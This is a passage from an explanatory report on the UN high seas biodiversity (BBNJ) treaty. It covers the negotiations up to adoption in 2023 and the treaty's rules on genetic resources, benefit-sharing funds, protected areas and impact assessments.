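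MarineLink, a trade news service, described the states that slowed the talks as a small group engaged in fishing and ocean mining. Their economic interests help explain why the objections mentioned existing fisheries bodies so often, but do not make the objections wrong. The Americans were right that states had left much of the existing law unused.

Some countries in the majority also had doubts. China, which negotiates alongside the G77, said that talks should begin only "if conditions are right", opposed a timetable and did not want binding mechanisms in the treaty. India warned that protected areas must not compromise the freedoms of the high seas. Several Latin American countries were not parties to UNCLOS and did not want to accept its rules indirectly. On the last day the G77 repeatedly left the room for consultations that were meant to take five minutes and usually took an hour.

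### Why the opponents gave way

By Friday of that week, the supporters wanted four things in the recommendations: a statement that the law had a gap, a finding that a treaty was feasible, a commitment to a legally binding treaty, and a conference to write it. They got only the commitment in full.

The group dropped every reference to a legal gap and instead stressed the need for a "comprehensive global regime" to "better address" the conservation and use of marine biodiversity. A government could read this as an admission that the law was incomplete or as a call to apply existing law better. The G77 had wanted the Assembly to affirm that a treaty was feasible, and the doubters had wanted to delete the point. In the end, the group wrote that it had "considered" feasibility, without saying what it had concluded.

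The doubters also obtained an assurance that the process "should not undermine" existing legal instruments and bodies. The G77 had resisted such language, but several supporters of a treaty, including Australia and New Zealand, wanted it too. A related sentence protected the legal position of states not party to UNCLOS.

The timetable took longest to agree. The European Union had proposed a conference in 2017, preceded by a preparatory committee. The United States and Russia supported a committee but would not commit to a conference. Russia's delegate said the process should be "result-bound and not time-bound", and some observers suspected a plan to delay real negotiations for as long as possible. Late at night, the delegates accepted a compromise from a regional group. A Preparatory Committee would work on the elements of a draft text in 2016 and 2017. The Assembly would then decide, before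 the end of its seventy-second session in September 2018, whether and when to convene a conference. Delegates adopted the recommendations at 2:25 on Saturday morning.

The opponents' reasons for consenting are harder to establish. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the treaty's relationship to existing bodies as the crucial issue, which suggests that the assurance was a major reason. Delaying the decision on a conference must have helped too, because a state that disliked the committee's results could still argue against going further. By then, few states were still opposed, and their leaders had promised at Rio to make a decision. Consenting also committed them to little, since a state can negotiate a treaty without having to join it.

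The General Assembly accepted the recommendations on 19 June 2015, three months before the Rio deadline. In resolution 69/292, it decided to develop a legally binding treaty under UNCLOS, settling a question that delegates had argued about since 2006.

### The Preparatory Committee's split outcome

The Preparatory Committee met four times in 2016 and 2017. It could recommend elements of a draft text to the Assembly but could not write the treaty. In January 2015, some delegates had feared that a stronger committee would negotiate the whole text and leave the conference only to approve it, while others had feared that a weaker one would be no different from the Working Group.

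At the last session, in July 2017, the members could not agree on a single set of elements. A large majority argued that the committee had done all it could to reach consensus. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed 5th Session of the Intergovernmental Conference (IGC) on BBNJ* (2023), the solution was a report with separate lists, one of elements on which most delegations agreed and another of the main issues on which they did not. The report stated that neither list reflected consensus. The members adopted it by consensus, along with a recommendation that the Assembly decide as soon as possible on convening a conference.

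This cleverly avoided the problem that had held up the Working Group. A delegation that disliked an element did not have to block the report, because including the element did not mean the delegation had accepted it. The process could then move to a conference with the power to write a treaty, but the conference still had to resolve nearly all the hard questions.

### The conference and the pandemic

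On 24 December 2017, in resolution 72/249, the General Assembly convened the Intergovernmental Conference to write the text of the treaty "as soon as possible". The conference had a mandate for four sessions, the last in the first half of 2020.

Delegates elected Rena Lee of Singapore as President at an organisational meeting in April 2018. They asked her for a short paper on the issues for discussion but insisted that it contain no treaty language. The first session, in September 2018, therefore went over positions on the four subjects again. For the second session, in March and April 2019, Lee wrote a paper that set out options in treaty language. Delegates first negotiated a full draft in August 2019, at the third of the four sessions in the mandate, nearly fifteen years after the Assembly had set up the Working Group.

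The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the fourth session, which had been planned for 2020. Delegates exchanged views on an online platform from September 2020 to February 2022, but Lee made clear that this would not replace negotiations. Two and a half years passed between the third session and the fourth. The pandemic accounts for about two of those years, since the sessions would have been some months apart anyway.

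When the conference met again in March 2022, each delegation could have only two people in the room at a time, and very few observers could attend. Delegations nevertheless began to submit their own wording, often jointly. They agreed to work from a joint proposal by several regions on impact assessments. They could not finish, and asked the General Assembly for more time.

### The breakdown of August 2022

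The fifth session ran from 15 to 26 August 2022, and many participants thought it the most productive so far. Lee circulated three versions of the draft in two weeks. But delegates could not agree on how to share the money from genetic resources, how the treaty's parties would make decisions, or which activities would need an impact assessment. Lee suspended the session on its last day.

Delegates even disagreed about which draft to use when talks resumed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–26 August 2022* (2022) describes how some preferred a version from 21 August, midway through the session, and objected that a later draft left out some views and so lacked consensus. The choice mattered because wording already in a draft is hard to remove when negotiators decide by consensus.

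Suspending the session preserved the compromises. The next meeting would still be part of the fifth session, and delegates agreed to pick up where they had left off, "as if from a long weekend". The break lasted almost six months. Lee then presented another draft, which included most of what the small groups had worked out in August.

### The final session

More than 400 delegates returned to New York on 20 February 2023. They spent the first week commenting on the draft, and Lee issued an updated version over the weekend. In the second week she told them to resolve the remaining disagreements in the text. This was difficult because many clauses depended on others, especially those on genetic resources and finance. The 2011 package had brought the blocs together by linking the subjects, so delegates could finish little of the text until they settled the hardest issues.

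The negotiators worked almost without a break from early on Friday 3 March. Heads of delegation met Lee behind closed doors while other groups worked on particular clauses. Early on Saturday morning the heads of delegation reached a compromise on genetic resources and money, and the talks moved on to the clauses that depended on it. Lee opened the final meeting with the words "The ship has reached the shore!" at 9:25 that evening, after some 36 hours of closed consultations.

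Most of the people who applauded had not seen the complete text, which the secretariat published almost 24 hours later. Delegates did not adopt the treaty that night. They passed the draft to an informal working group to correct the English and make the six official language versions match. Lee said that nobody would reopen the substance. Russia complained that unofficial deadlines had affected the quality of the work and that the working conditions were exhausting, and it reserved the right to propose amendments. Nicaragua objected that smaller developing countries had found it hard to take part.

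### What Rena Lee's methods changed

Lee gradually moved the delegates on to a single text. *Pathways of scientific input into intergovernmental negotiations*, a study of how scientists took part in the talks, notes that as President she supplied the draft, with support from the UN's law of the sea division. Delegates would not have accepted a draft from her in 2018, but by the end of the second session several were asking for treaty text without options. A delegation whose own option is in the text can defend it session after session without having to compromise, but when there is only one wording, a delegation that dislikes it must object openly and suggest something that others can accept.

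Lee also moved much of the bargaining out of the formal meetings, again partly because delegates had asked for it. They met in what UN diplomats call "informal informals", where reporters may not attribute statements to speakers. A delegate could therefore try out a concession without seeing it quoted as a change in national policy. Small groups drafted compromises and brought them back to these meetings. A small group had already produced the 2011 compromise behind closed doors, but Lee used closed meetings far more systematically.

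The closed consultations at the end let the heads of delegation make trades across the whole treaty. Large delegations had sent different experts for each subject, and an expert on impact assessments had no authority to offer a concession on money.

These methods were harder on small delegations. A country with two diplomats could not follow several groups at once, yet it needed to understand every part of a deal that might include concessions on all four subjects. The methods also shut observers out of the decisive talks. Turnover among negotiators added to the difficulty, since new delegates reopened questions their predecessors had already discussed.

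It is unclear how much Lee's methods contributed to the result. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates praised her, but people who have just finished a negotiation tend to praise whoever chaired it. Researchers who followed the talks are more cautious. *Shake it Off*, a study of the failed August 2022 session, mentions changed working methods and the three drafts. *The ship has reached the shore*, a study of the final session, calls that session's success "somewhat surprising" and complicated to explain. It treats the changing methods as one of several influences, along with the pressures on delegates and the wide range of interested parties. Lee's methods probably made an agreement possible once governments wanted one, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because much the same methods had failed six months earlier.

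### Adoption

The working group on the text finished its corrections after meetings in April and May. The conference met again on 19 June 2023 and adopted the treaty by consensus. *And so it begins* (Tiller and Mendenhall, 2023) describes the meeting as celebratory.

Russia then distanced itself from the consensus, and the conference recorded this in a footnote to its report. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Further resumed 5th Session of the Intergovernmental Conference (IGC) on BBNJ* (2023), the Russian delegate argued that the treaty would place existing organisations under a new global body and that its parties could create protected areas by a simple vote, for political reasons and without enough research. He also said that the treaty put conservation ahead of legitimate uses of the sea. Russia had raised much the same concerns in 2015. But the delegate did not demand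 a vote, which he said was out of respect for the many developing countries that believed the treaty would serve their interests.

Venezuela joined the consensus but stated that this did not change its position as a state outside UNCLOS. No other country is recorded as distancing itself from the decision, including the four others that were still unconvinced in January 2015.

### Consensus and the pace of the talks

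Many supporters of the treaty blame the delay on consensus decision-making. In 2012 and again in 2015, most states were ready to start formal negotiations, but a handful blocked them. These supporters think the majority could have outvoted the handful in the General Assembly and had a treaty years earlier.

The record supports this complaint better for some years than for others. Until about 2010 the supporters had no common plan to put to a vote, because the European Union and the G77 disagreed about what should come first. The complaint is strongest for 2012 to 2015, when the two blocs had agreed on the package and wanted to negotiate, but the opponents insisted on further study. That delayed the talks by up to three years. The concession on the timetable in January 2015 caused much less delay than the disappointment at the time would suggest. Both the European Union and the G77 had proposed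 a preparatory committee, and the conference that the Europeans wanted in 2017 held its first full session in September 2018. The pandemic then added about two years, which had nothing to do with the decision rule.

The opposing view is that consensus gave the treaty its breadth. IDDRI, a French research institute, called the agreement of March 2023 "a striking success for multilateralism". If the majority had forced a vote in 2012, it would have started negotiations against the wishes of the United States, Japan and Russia, with little prospect of binding them. By continuing to talk, supporters won over Norway before 2015 and found wording that the remaining opponents would not block.

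The evidence for this view is weaker than it looks, because nobody can tell whether those states would have walked out after a vote. They might have joined the negotiations anyway to protect their interests, as states often do. Their silence in June 2023 is also weak evidence, since adopting the treaty did not bind them. Whether consensus secured broad support depends on how many of the reluctant states later ratified.

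## The bargain over genetic resources and money

Marine genetic resources, material from marine organisms that contains genes of actual or potential value, were the hardest subject in the closed talks of March 2023. A microbe from a hot vent on the deep seabed may produce an enzyme that keeps working at temperatures that destroy most enzymes, and a company can sell it to laboratories or factories. Finding one takes an ocean-going ship, equipment that works under kilometres of water and a laboratory that can read and test genes. Few states have all of these, and those states also held most of the patents. Most UN members had little prospect of collecting these resources themselves, and many claimed a share of what others might earn.

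Nobody knew how much that would be. A developing country that conceded might be giving up a large sum, and a government with a large drug industry might be accepting a levy on products that would never exist.

UNCLOS did not settle who owned marine genetic resources beyond national jurisdiction. Its benefit-sharing rules cover only the minerals of the Area, while the freedoms of the high seas apply to the water above, and the same microbe can live in both the sediment and the water.

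### Common heritage or freedom of the high seas

The deep seabed belongs to all humanity, and supporters of the common heritage principle argued that the organisms living there should too. They thought it arbitrary that states should share a lump of ore while the sponge growing on it went to whoever picked it first. In their view, UNCLOS listed only minerals because its negotiators knew almost nothing about life at that depth. They also argued that a freedom to collect was unfair because it is worth little to a country without a ship.

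Supporters of the freedom of the high seas argued that states had agreed to define the Area's resources as minerals, so everything else stayed under the general freedoms, which include scientific research. They added that mining uses up ore, while research usually needs only a few grams of sponge, and anyone can copy a gene sequence without reducing the supply. Most samples lead to no product, and whoever paid for the voyage bears the loss, so a licence or a levy might discourage the research that everyone hoped to benefit from.

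Supporters of high-seas freedom had the stronger legal argument, because the definition in UNCLOS is hard to read any other way. Their practical argument is weaker than it looks, because even though a sequence can be copied without limit, a patent on its use lets the holder exclude others, usually for twenty years.

The delegates ended up including both common heritage and the freedom of the high seas. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many supported common heritage in the treaty's list of principles, and that others wanted the freedom of the high seas beside it for balance. Some preferred to leave both out of the preamble as the "path of least resistance". Article 7 lists the common heritage principle "which is set out in the Convention", followed by the freedom of marine scientific research "together with other freedoms of the high seas".

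The treaty's reference to UNCLOS lets governments read the common heritage principle in different ways. Those that think it covers only minerals can point out that UNCLOS sets it out for minerals, while others can answer that the principle now guides a treaty about living things, where it would be pointless if it covered only minerals.

The treaty's rules on access follow the freedom of the high seas, while its duty to share benefits comes closer to common heritage. Under Article 11, any party, regardless of its location, may collect genetic resources, and so may people and companies under its jurisdiction. No state may claim sovereignty over the resources, and collecting them creates no claim to any part of the sea. The article also declares these activities to be for the benefit of all humanity.

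One negotiating bloc also told the conference that it could not accept the article on the treaty's general objective unless the article included benefit-sharing. The adopted objective mentions only conservation and sustainable use. Benefit-sharing appears instead among the principles and in the objectives of the part on genetic resources.

### From the seabed to a product

Suppose a university in a country that has joined the treaty wants to collect sponges from a seamount on the high seas. Under Article 12, its government must make sure that the Clearing-House Mechanism, the treaty's information platform, receives notice six months before the collection or as early as possible. The notice covers the purpose of the research, the material sought, the area, the ship, the methods and any opportunities for scientists from developing countries to take part.

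This is only a notice, so no country or committee can refuse the voyage. Under the CBD's rules, by contrast, the country that provides genetic material can normally withhold its consent. Once the notice arrives, the platform automatically generates a "BBNJ standardized batch identifier", a code that should stay with the samples and the data taken from them.

A further notice is due within a year of the collection. It must include the repository or database that holds the samples and sequences, the place and depth of the collection, and any findings. Parties must ensure, as far as practicable, that this material can be identified as coming from beyond national jurisdiction. Every two years, databases and, where practicable, sample repositories must report on access to material with an identifier. These reports are aggregate, so they need not show which company accessed which sample or sequence.

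If a company then studies the sponge's genes or chemistry, the government with jurisdiction over the company must ensure that the platform receives another notice. This notice covers where to find any publications, patents and products, and later the sales figures, though patent and sales information is required only if it is available. The treaty requires no such notice for a company in a country that hasn't joined. Tracing a product back to the seabed therefore depends on governments and laboratories sending every notice, and some of them have little reason to do so. In April 2026 the Preparatory Commission, the UN body preparing the treaty's institutions, was still arranging a prototype of the platform.

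Many deep-sea research ships belong to governments. Most of the treaty exempts government ships on non-commercial service, but the part on genetic resources covers them, with an exception for military activities. Parties must also aim to ensure that researchers use traditional knowledge about these resources only with the free, prior and informed consent or approval of the Indigenous peoples and local communities that hold it.

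The non-monetary benefits that parties share include access to samples and sequence data, open scientific data, training and marine technology. Samples and their sequence data must be deposited in a publicly accessible collection or database within three years of the start of their use, or as soon as they become available. The operator of the collection may charge reasonable costs and may give researchers from developing countries better terms. These rules will probably help a university in Brazil or India sooner than a small island state with no genetics laboratory, which would first need the training.

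### Sequence data

Digital sequence information usually means the order of the chemical letters in DNA, stored as computer data. A laboratory can download the sequence of a sponge gene, order a synthetic copy and develop a product without handling the sponge. If the treaty had covered only physical samples, a company could have avoided the duty to share by working from the data.

According to *The Agreement Under the U.N. Convention on the Law of the Sea*, delegates agreed to cover this information late in the talks, at the resumed session of early 2023, after the CBD's parties had decided in December 2022 that countries should share the benefits from sequence data fairly. Progress under the CBD made it easier to agree in New York, as it had with the Nagoya Protocol in 2010.

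The treaty does not define "digital sequence information". The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Package Deal Approach* (2026) explains that no internationally recognised definition existed at the time, and that the CBD's parties are now negotiating one. This leaves it unclear what companies will owe. If a company designs an enzyme by comparing thousands of sequences, three of them from the high seas, the text does not settle how much of the product's value counts as a benefit to share.

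### Older samples, patents and fish

Freezers and databases already hold much material from the high seas. Some delegates wanted the treaty to cover only material collected after it took effect, while others wanted it to cover earlier collections too. Under the compromise in Article 10, the rules also apply to new uses of old material unless a state opts out when it joins. If a laboratory develops a drug in 2029 from a sponge collected in 2015, its government must give notice of that use unless it has opted out. If the sponge was collected in 2028, after the government joined, the government must give notice even if it opted out. An opt-out therefore gives laboratories a reason to prefer older samples, though this will matter less as the collections age.

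The treaty has no article on intellectual property. One proposal would have kept patents from undermining benefit-sharing and helped trace where genetic material came from. Opponents raised the risk of conflicting obligations, the territorial nature of patents and the question of whether applicants would have to disclose the material's origin. A company can therefore patent an invention based on a high-seas gene under ordinary national law, and the treaty does not require it to disclose the gene's origin in its application.

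Every tuna contains genes, so without an exception, catching tuna might have counted as collecting genetic resources. Article 10 excludes fishing that international law already regulates, and fish known to have been caught that way. The exclusion ends when someone studies the fish for its genes or chemistry. A fishing company that sells toothfish to restaurants has no duties under this part of the treaty, but a company that examines the same fish for a protein that prevents freezing does. The exclusion protected fishing fleets from a new levy, and developing countries gave up little by accepting it, since their claim had always concerned biotechnology.

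### What developed parties pay

Delegates dropped the word "royalties" during the final session and left the terms for sharing profits to the Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of the treaty's members. Until the COP decides on them, Article 14 requires developed parties to make an annual payment to a special fund for developing countries. Each owes half of its assessed contribution, which is its share of the COP's budget:

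Payment to the special fund = 0.5 × the party's share × the COP's budget

The COP has not yet adopted a budget. If it were $10 million a year, a developed party with an 8 per cent share would pay $800,000 towards the budget and another $400,000 to the special fund. Under this formula, the fund would receive $3.5 million a year if developed parties together paid 70 per cent of the budget, and at most $5 million if they paid all of it. That would cover training courses and some laboratory equipment but would be far too little to buy a deep-sea research ship.

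Each country's share follows the UN's budget scale, which depends mainly on national income and takes no account of how many genes the country's companies use. Two countries with similar incomes therefore pay about the same, even if only one has a biotechnology industry. This makes the payment easy to calculate, and developing countries do not have to wait for a successful drug to receive money. But a company that earns a billion dollars from a deep-sea enzyme adds nothing to the fund unless the COP adopts further rules.

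Those rules may include a payment when a product reaches a certain stage of development, a percentage of sales, or a regular fee that rises with a country's overall activity. The COP must first seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a three-quarters majority of the parties voting. If 80 parties vote, 60 can adopt a scheme and 21 can block it. A party that needs time to change its laws may delay applying the scheme for up to four years, but must keep making the annual payment until then.

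### Capacity-building and the three funds

The treaty's part on capacity-building and technology transfer commits parties to helping developing members take part in high-seas research and carry out the agreement. The help can include training, data, equipment and joint research, and it should follow needs identified by the receiving countries. Technology should come on fair and favourable terms, but the supplier also has to agree to them, so a developing country can't use the treaty to force a company to hand over a patented instrument.

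Article 52 provides money for this work through three funds. A voluntary trust fund pays for delegates from developing countries to attend meetings. A special fund supports training, technology transfer, implementation of the treaty, and conservation by Indigenous peoples and local communities. Its money comes from the annual payments by developed parties, any future payments linked to genetic resources, and donations, including from companies. The third is the trust fund of the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international body that already finances environmental projects in developing countries.

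Developed parties have owed the annual payment since the treaty took effect. The University of New South Wales's *BBNJ treaty enters into force* (2026) describes the money as committed but unable to flow until the special fund has its governance, banking and access procedures. The amounts will also be unknown until the COP adopts a budget.

### What the Preparatory Commission settled

The Preparatory Commission could only recommend decisions to the COP, which is due to meet for the first time in January 2027. At its last session, from 23 March to 2 April 2026, the Commission approved a draft agreement with the GEF. If a party objects that a GEF project conflicts with the COP's guidance, and the COP sees merit in the objection, the COP can ask the GEF to reconsider but cannot overrule the GEF's governing council.

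The Commission had already missed one chance to influence the GEF's spending. The GEF plans its funding in four-year rounds, and UNSW's *Time is ticking for high seas conservation* (2025) reported that the Commission would send no guidance for the 2026–2030 round. Some delegations doubted the Commission's authority to give it, and time ran out.

The delegates also argued at length over how to set up the special fund. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Session of the Preparatory Commission for the Entry into Force* (2026) records that some wanted to model it on an earlier biodiversity fund, while others insisted on a fund separate from the GEF. They disagreed, too, about whether every party should help design it. They settled on a 35-member committee to draft the fund's founding document for the COP's second meeting. According to UNSW (2026), 12 members would come from developed parties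 and 19 from developing ones, with two seats each for Indigenous peoples and local communities. UNSW expects this to take at least another two years, so the fund may not open before 2028.

The draft financial rules would cap any party's share of the budget at 22 per cent and set a minimum of 0.001 per cent. On a budget of $10 million, the largest possible contribution would be $2.2 million and the smallest $100. A least developed country would pay at most 0.01 per cent, or $1,000. Delegates did not agree on other parts of the rules, including how to treat parties that fall behind on their payments. They agreed that a finance committee would only advise on the budget, but did not settle who would sit on it or whether the largest contributors would have reserved seats.

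The voluntary trust fund held $637,000 in April and had helped 33 delegates attend. The Bulletin reports that the fund's draft terms allow one funded delegate for each developing party, and up to two for the least developed, landlocked and small island states. UNSW writes that the COP must still choose between one delegate and "at least one". The choice matters most to small delegations, which struggled to keep up with the treaty talks.

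### Who gained and who conceded

On principles, developing countries did better than their position in 2011 suggested. That year, Japan and the United States argued that anyone could collect these genes freely. Twelve years later, the conference adopted a treaty that mentions common heritage, requires profits to be shared and covers sequence data. Developed states also agreed to make payments that start before anyone has sold a product, and that a three-quarters majority could later replace those payments with a scheme for sharing profits.

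The states with ships and laboratories gave up much less on the practical terms. Their researchers need no licence, their companies can still obtain patents, and no one owes a percentage of sales yet. Developing countries gave up the idea of an authority that could grant or refuse access, as the International Seabed Authority does for minerals. They accepted a small but regular income and the chance to argue for more at the COP.

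Some observers doubt that the money will arrive in useful amounts. IISD's *Financing Our Ocean Commons* calls the finance provisions "largely aspirational" until parties put them into operation. In April 2026 Palau, speaking for the small island states, complained that "progress was less than the moment demanded" and that many of the disputes had nothing to do with the ocean. The complaint is fair about the special fund, since nearly three years after adopting the treaty, states had agreed only on a committee to design the fund.

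Critics on the other side object to the cost and to the burden on research, which the United States warned of in 2011. A university that collects sponges must now supply information before and after every voyage, even though most samples will never earn anything. The burden looks modest, since expeditions already record most of this information and no one can veto the trip. In 2026 several delegations also asked for cheaper ways to run the special fund, including through existing institutions. Their concern is reasonable, because the fund might collect only a few million dollars a year, and a separate secretariat and trustee could use up a good part of that.

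## Protected areas, impact assessments and the existing bodies

No international body regulated bioprospecting before the treaty, so delegates could write rules for it without intruding on an existing mandate. Protected areas were harder because a useful one usually has to restrict fishing, mining or shipping, and international organisations already regulated all three. Impact assessments raised the same difficulty, because some of those organisations had their own assessment rules. Governments argued throughout the talks about how far a new treaty could regulate activities these organisations already covered.

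### The non-undermining rule

The General Assembly's June 2015 resolution repeated the assurance that the doubters had obtained that January: the process "should not undermine" existing bodies. Scott and Liu (2025), in *The Prospects of the High Seas Treaty*, explain that diplomats had carefully negotiated the phrase so that governments could read it in different ways. On the mildest reading, a new treaty must not make existing measures less effective. On stricter readings, it must not duplicate the mandates of existing bodies, manage activities directly at the global level, or interfere with those bodies at all.

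The phrase mattered most for fishing. The Working Group's 2014 report described unsustainable fishing as the greatest threat to biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction. At the Preparatory Committee's first meeting in 2016, Iceland, Japan and Russia wanted the treaty to leave fisheries out, while the African Group, Norway, New Zealand, the United States and several others wanted to include them. The G77 and China wanted the treaty to address every activity that can affect marine biodiversity without undermining the mandates of existing bodies. Their position did not settle what should happen where a fisheries body already had the mandate.

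The General Assembly extended the assurance when it convened the conference in December 2017. The 2015 wording had mentioned only the process, but the new version, restated in a United Nations conference document, was that "the process and its result" should not undermine existing bodies. The assurance therefore clearly limited the treaty's contents too.

By then governments held two main views of what the assurance meant. Suppose a fisheries commission lets trawlers work the summit of the seamount as long as they move away after hauling up coral. If the assurance protects the commission's measures, the new treaty must not weaken the move-away rule, but its parties could still ban trawling there completely, since a ship that stays away from the summit breaks neither rule. If the assurance protects the commission's mandate, the parties could not ban trawling there even if the commission had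 set no rules for it.

China took the stricter view, arguing that the new COP should not directly establish a protected area where a competent body existed, whether or not that body had acted. In 1973, by contrast, it had proposed a "unified international fishery organisation" that would work through regional committees. Greenpeace argued against the stricter view in 2017, saying that if the treaty could not duplicate any existing competence, "there would be little left" for it to do.

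Delegates argued for both views at the final session in 2023. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, one proposal would have required parties to interpret the treaty in a way that "respects the competences of, and does not undermine" existing bodies. Others argued that parties should only have to avoid undermining the effectiveness of those bodies' measures. Article 5 as adopted uses neither version. It requires parties to interpret and apply the treaty so that it "does not undermine" existing instruments and bodies and "promotes coherence and coordination" with them, but it does not define undermining.

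The stricter wording reappears in the treaty's part on protected areas, where the COP must "respect the competences of, and not undermine" existing bodies. A government that wants to keep the COP out of fishing therefore has its strongest textual support in the provisions where it most needs it.

Supporters of the treaty, as well as opponents, have shown concern for the existing bodies. Chile, which has offered to host the treaty's secretariat, declared that the agreement shall "in no way undermine" the regimes to which Chile belongs. Its list of those regimes, reproduced in the legal database i-law, includes the South Pacific fisheries organisation, the Seabed Authority and the IMO.

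### A protected area from proposal to binding rule

Under the treaty, a marine protected area is a defined area that states designate and manage for long-term conservation goals. It may allow sustainable use that fits those goals, so it need not be closed to all ships.

Suppose two island states that have joined the treaty want to protect the seamount. They send the secretariat a proposal with a map, a description of the corals and the human activities that affect them, the conservation goals and a draft management plan. They must also show how the site meets criteria listed in an annex and name any measures that existing bodies have already taken. Collecting this information for a summit 800 metres down may require a research voyage, which few island states could pay for alone.

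The secretariat publishes the proposal and passes it to the Scientific and Technical Body, the treaty's expert committee, for a preliminary review of whether it contains the required information. If any is missing, the two states have to add it.

Consultation follows and is open to anyone with an interest. The secretariat invites comments from governments, especially those of nearby coastal states, and from scientists, civil society, and Indigenous Peoples and local communities with relevant knowledge. It also asks the existing bodies which parts of the management plan fall within their competence and what further measures they could take. For high seas completely surrounded by exclusive economic zones, the proposing states must also answer the surrounding states' comments in writing. The treaty requires the consultation to have a time limit but does not specify how long it should be.

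The two states then revise the proposal or explain why they have not accepted a comment. The Scientific and Technical Body assesses the result and makes a recommendation, which it will often have to do with little data. The treaty lets parties act on incomplete evidence under the "precautionary principle or precautionary approach, as appropriate", a wording delegates chose because they could not agree on either term. UNCLOS does not explicitly provide for precaution (The Commonwealth, 2026).

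The COP normally makes the decision by consensus. If consensus fails, the parties must first decide, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, that they have exhausted all efforts to agree. They can then establish the protected area by a three-quarters majority. If 84 parties vote, 56 can end the search for consensus, 63 can adopt the proposal and 22 can block it.

These votes are an important change from how some older bodies make decisions. The commission that manages marine life around Antarctica decides by consensus, and Scott and Liu report that China has used this rule to delay new protected areas there. Some observers had feared that China would obtain the same rule in the new treaty. One delegation still recorded a reservation about voting when Lee announced the compromise in March 2023.

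A decision becomes binding 120 days after the meeting, except on any party that objects in writing within that period. The objecting party must give at least one of three grounds: the decision conflicts with the treaty or with the party's rights under UNCLOS, it discriminates against the party without justification, or the party cannot practicably comply. The objection lapses after three years unless the party renews it.

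A party that objects to a protected area must still adopt alternative measures "equivalent in effect" and avoid actions that would undermine the decision. But the treaty makes an exception for actions essential to the party's rights and duties under UNCLOS. Fishing on the high seas is one of those rights, so a fishing state could try to interpret the exception very broadly, although UNCLOS attaches conservation duties to that right.

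Once the protected area exists, each party must apply the rules to its own ships and report to the COP on what it has done. A party may also impose stricter rules on its ships than the COP has adopted. The Scientific and Technical Body reviews the area periodically. The COP's decision does not bind ships from states outside the treaty, and there is no new patrol to enforce it.

### What the COP may order inside the area

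The COP can establish a protected area, but its power over each activity inside depends on whether another body already regulates that activity. Delegates settled this at the 2023 session, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls their agreement a breakthrough. The COP may cooperate with existing bodies and adopt measures compatible with theirs. If a proposed measure falls within another body's competence, the COP may recommend that the body and the treaty's parties adopt it.

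For the seamount, this means the COP could make binding rules on how bioprospectors collect sponges, because no other body regulates them. It could ask the fisheries commission to close the summit to trawling, but the commission's members would decide under their own voting rules. The same applies to the Seabed Authority on mining and the IMO on discharges from ships. The COP could therefore create a protected area where trawlers keep fishing until the commission acts.

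When Bell and colleagues counted, no regional body could make binding rules for bottom fishing in roughly one quarter of the high seas. The COP has more freedom there, and could apparently forbid trawling by parties' ships without encroaching on another body's mandate. If states later set up a fisheries organisation for those waters, the COP would review the ban in close cooperation with the new organisation and decide whether to keep, change or revoke it.

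The word "compatible" reopens the old disagreement. Conservation groups can argue that a trawling ban is compatible with a commission's move-away rule because a ship can obey both. A fishing state can answer that trawling is within the commission's competence, where the treaty lets the COP only make recommendations. The fishing state probably has the better argument, since the provision on recommendations would have little purpose if the COP could adopt the same measures itself.

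A recommendation can still have some effect, because parties must promote suitable measures in the other bodies they belong to. If enough members of the fisheries commission are also parties to the treaty, the governments that voted for the protected area could vote for the fishing closure too.

Territorial disputes may limit the COP further. Article 18 keeps protected areas out of waters within national jurisdiction and bars states from using them to support or deny a claim to sovereignty. At the last Preparatory Commission session, some delegations wanted a procedural rule to implement it, and one version would have let a single state veto a protected area in waters it claimed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Session of the Preparatory Commission* (2026) records that many parties found this unacceptable.

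The draft that went to the COP lets a state notify the secretariat that a proposal raises concerns under Article 18. The COP may then look at proposals "referred to under Article 18" but may not decide on them. If one state's notification is enough to prevent a decision, the rule would work much like a veto. The Philippines insisted that it creates no veto of any kind, and seven states, including Brazil, Chile and India, reserved their positions.

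### Emergencies

The ordinary procedure would be far too slow if a marine heatwave began to kill the corals or a ship sank on the summit and leaked chemicals. Article 24 therefore requires the COP to adopt emergency measures, where necessary, when a natural phenomenon or a human-caused disaster has done serious or irreversible harm or is likely to. Here too, existing bodies have priority, and the COP may act only if neither they nor the treaty's other provisions can manage the harm in time. Emergency measures end after two years at most.

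The COP can adopt emergency measures between its regular meetings, and the draft rules of April 2026 would let its President call a virtual meeting to do so. Many delegates wanted parties to receive the relevant information at least 30 days before the meeting. One delegate preferred to consider an in-person meeting first, but observer organisations warned that this might come too late. A 30-day notice period might be acceptable for a coral disease that spreads over a season, but it would make the measures of little use against a chemical leak.

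### One activity through an impact assessment

The treaty supplies the procedure that Article 206 of UNCLOS lacked. Suppose a company wants to moor a large fish farm above the seamount, and the government with jurisdiction over the project has joined the treaty. Uneaten feed and waste would sink towards the corals.

The government must first screen the project to see whether it needs a full assessment. It must do this if the farm may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" on the marine environment, or if the farm's effects are unknown or poorly understood. Few people have studied what farm waste does to corals at that depth, so the farm would easily meet this test. The government has to consider the technology, the site's vulnerability, how long the project will last and the farm's combined effect with other activities.

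A full assessment has a higher threshold, which delegates took from Article 206. The government must have reasonable grounds for believing that the farm may cause "substantial pollution of or significant and harmful changes to" the marine environment. If it screens the farm and finds that the likely harm falls below this level, it does not have to do a full assessment, but it must use the treaty's platform to publish the information that supports its finding.

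If the farm meets the higher threshold, the government decides which effects to study and makes sure they are studied. The report must describe the site's condition before the project, the likely damage (including cumulative damage), ways to reduce it, reasonable alternatives, and what remains uncertain. The government publishes a draft and consults other states and the public. The Scientific and Technical Body may comment on the draft.

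The government then decides whether to approve the farm. It may do so only after determining that it has made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the farm can operate without significant adverse impacts. This is a duty to try, and the government itself first judges whether its efforts were sufficient. After approval, it must monitor the farm and publish reports. If it finds significant harm that was not foreseen in the assessment, it must review its approval and require remedies or, where appropriate, stop the activity.

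A project inside a state's own waters can also harm the high seas. A party may assess such a project under its national procedure instead of the treaty's, but it must publish the results in the same way.

### Who has the last word

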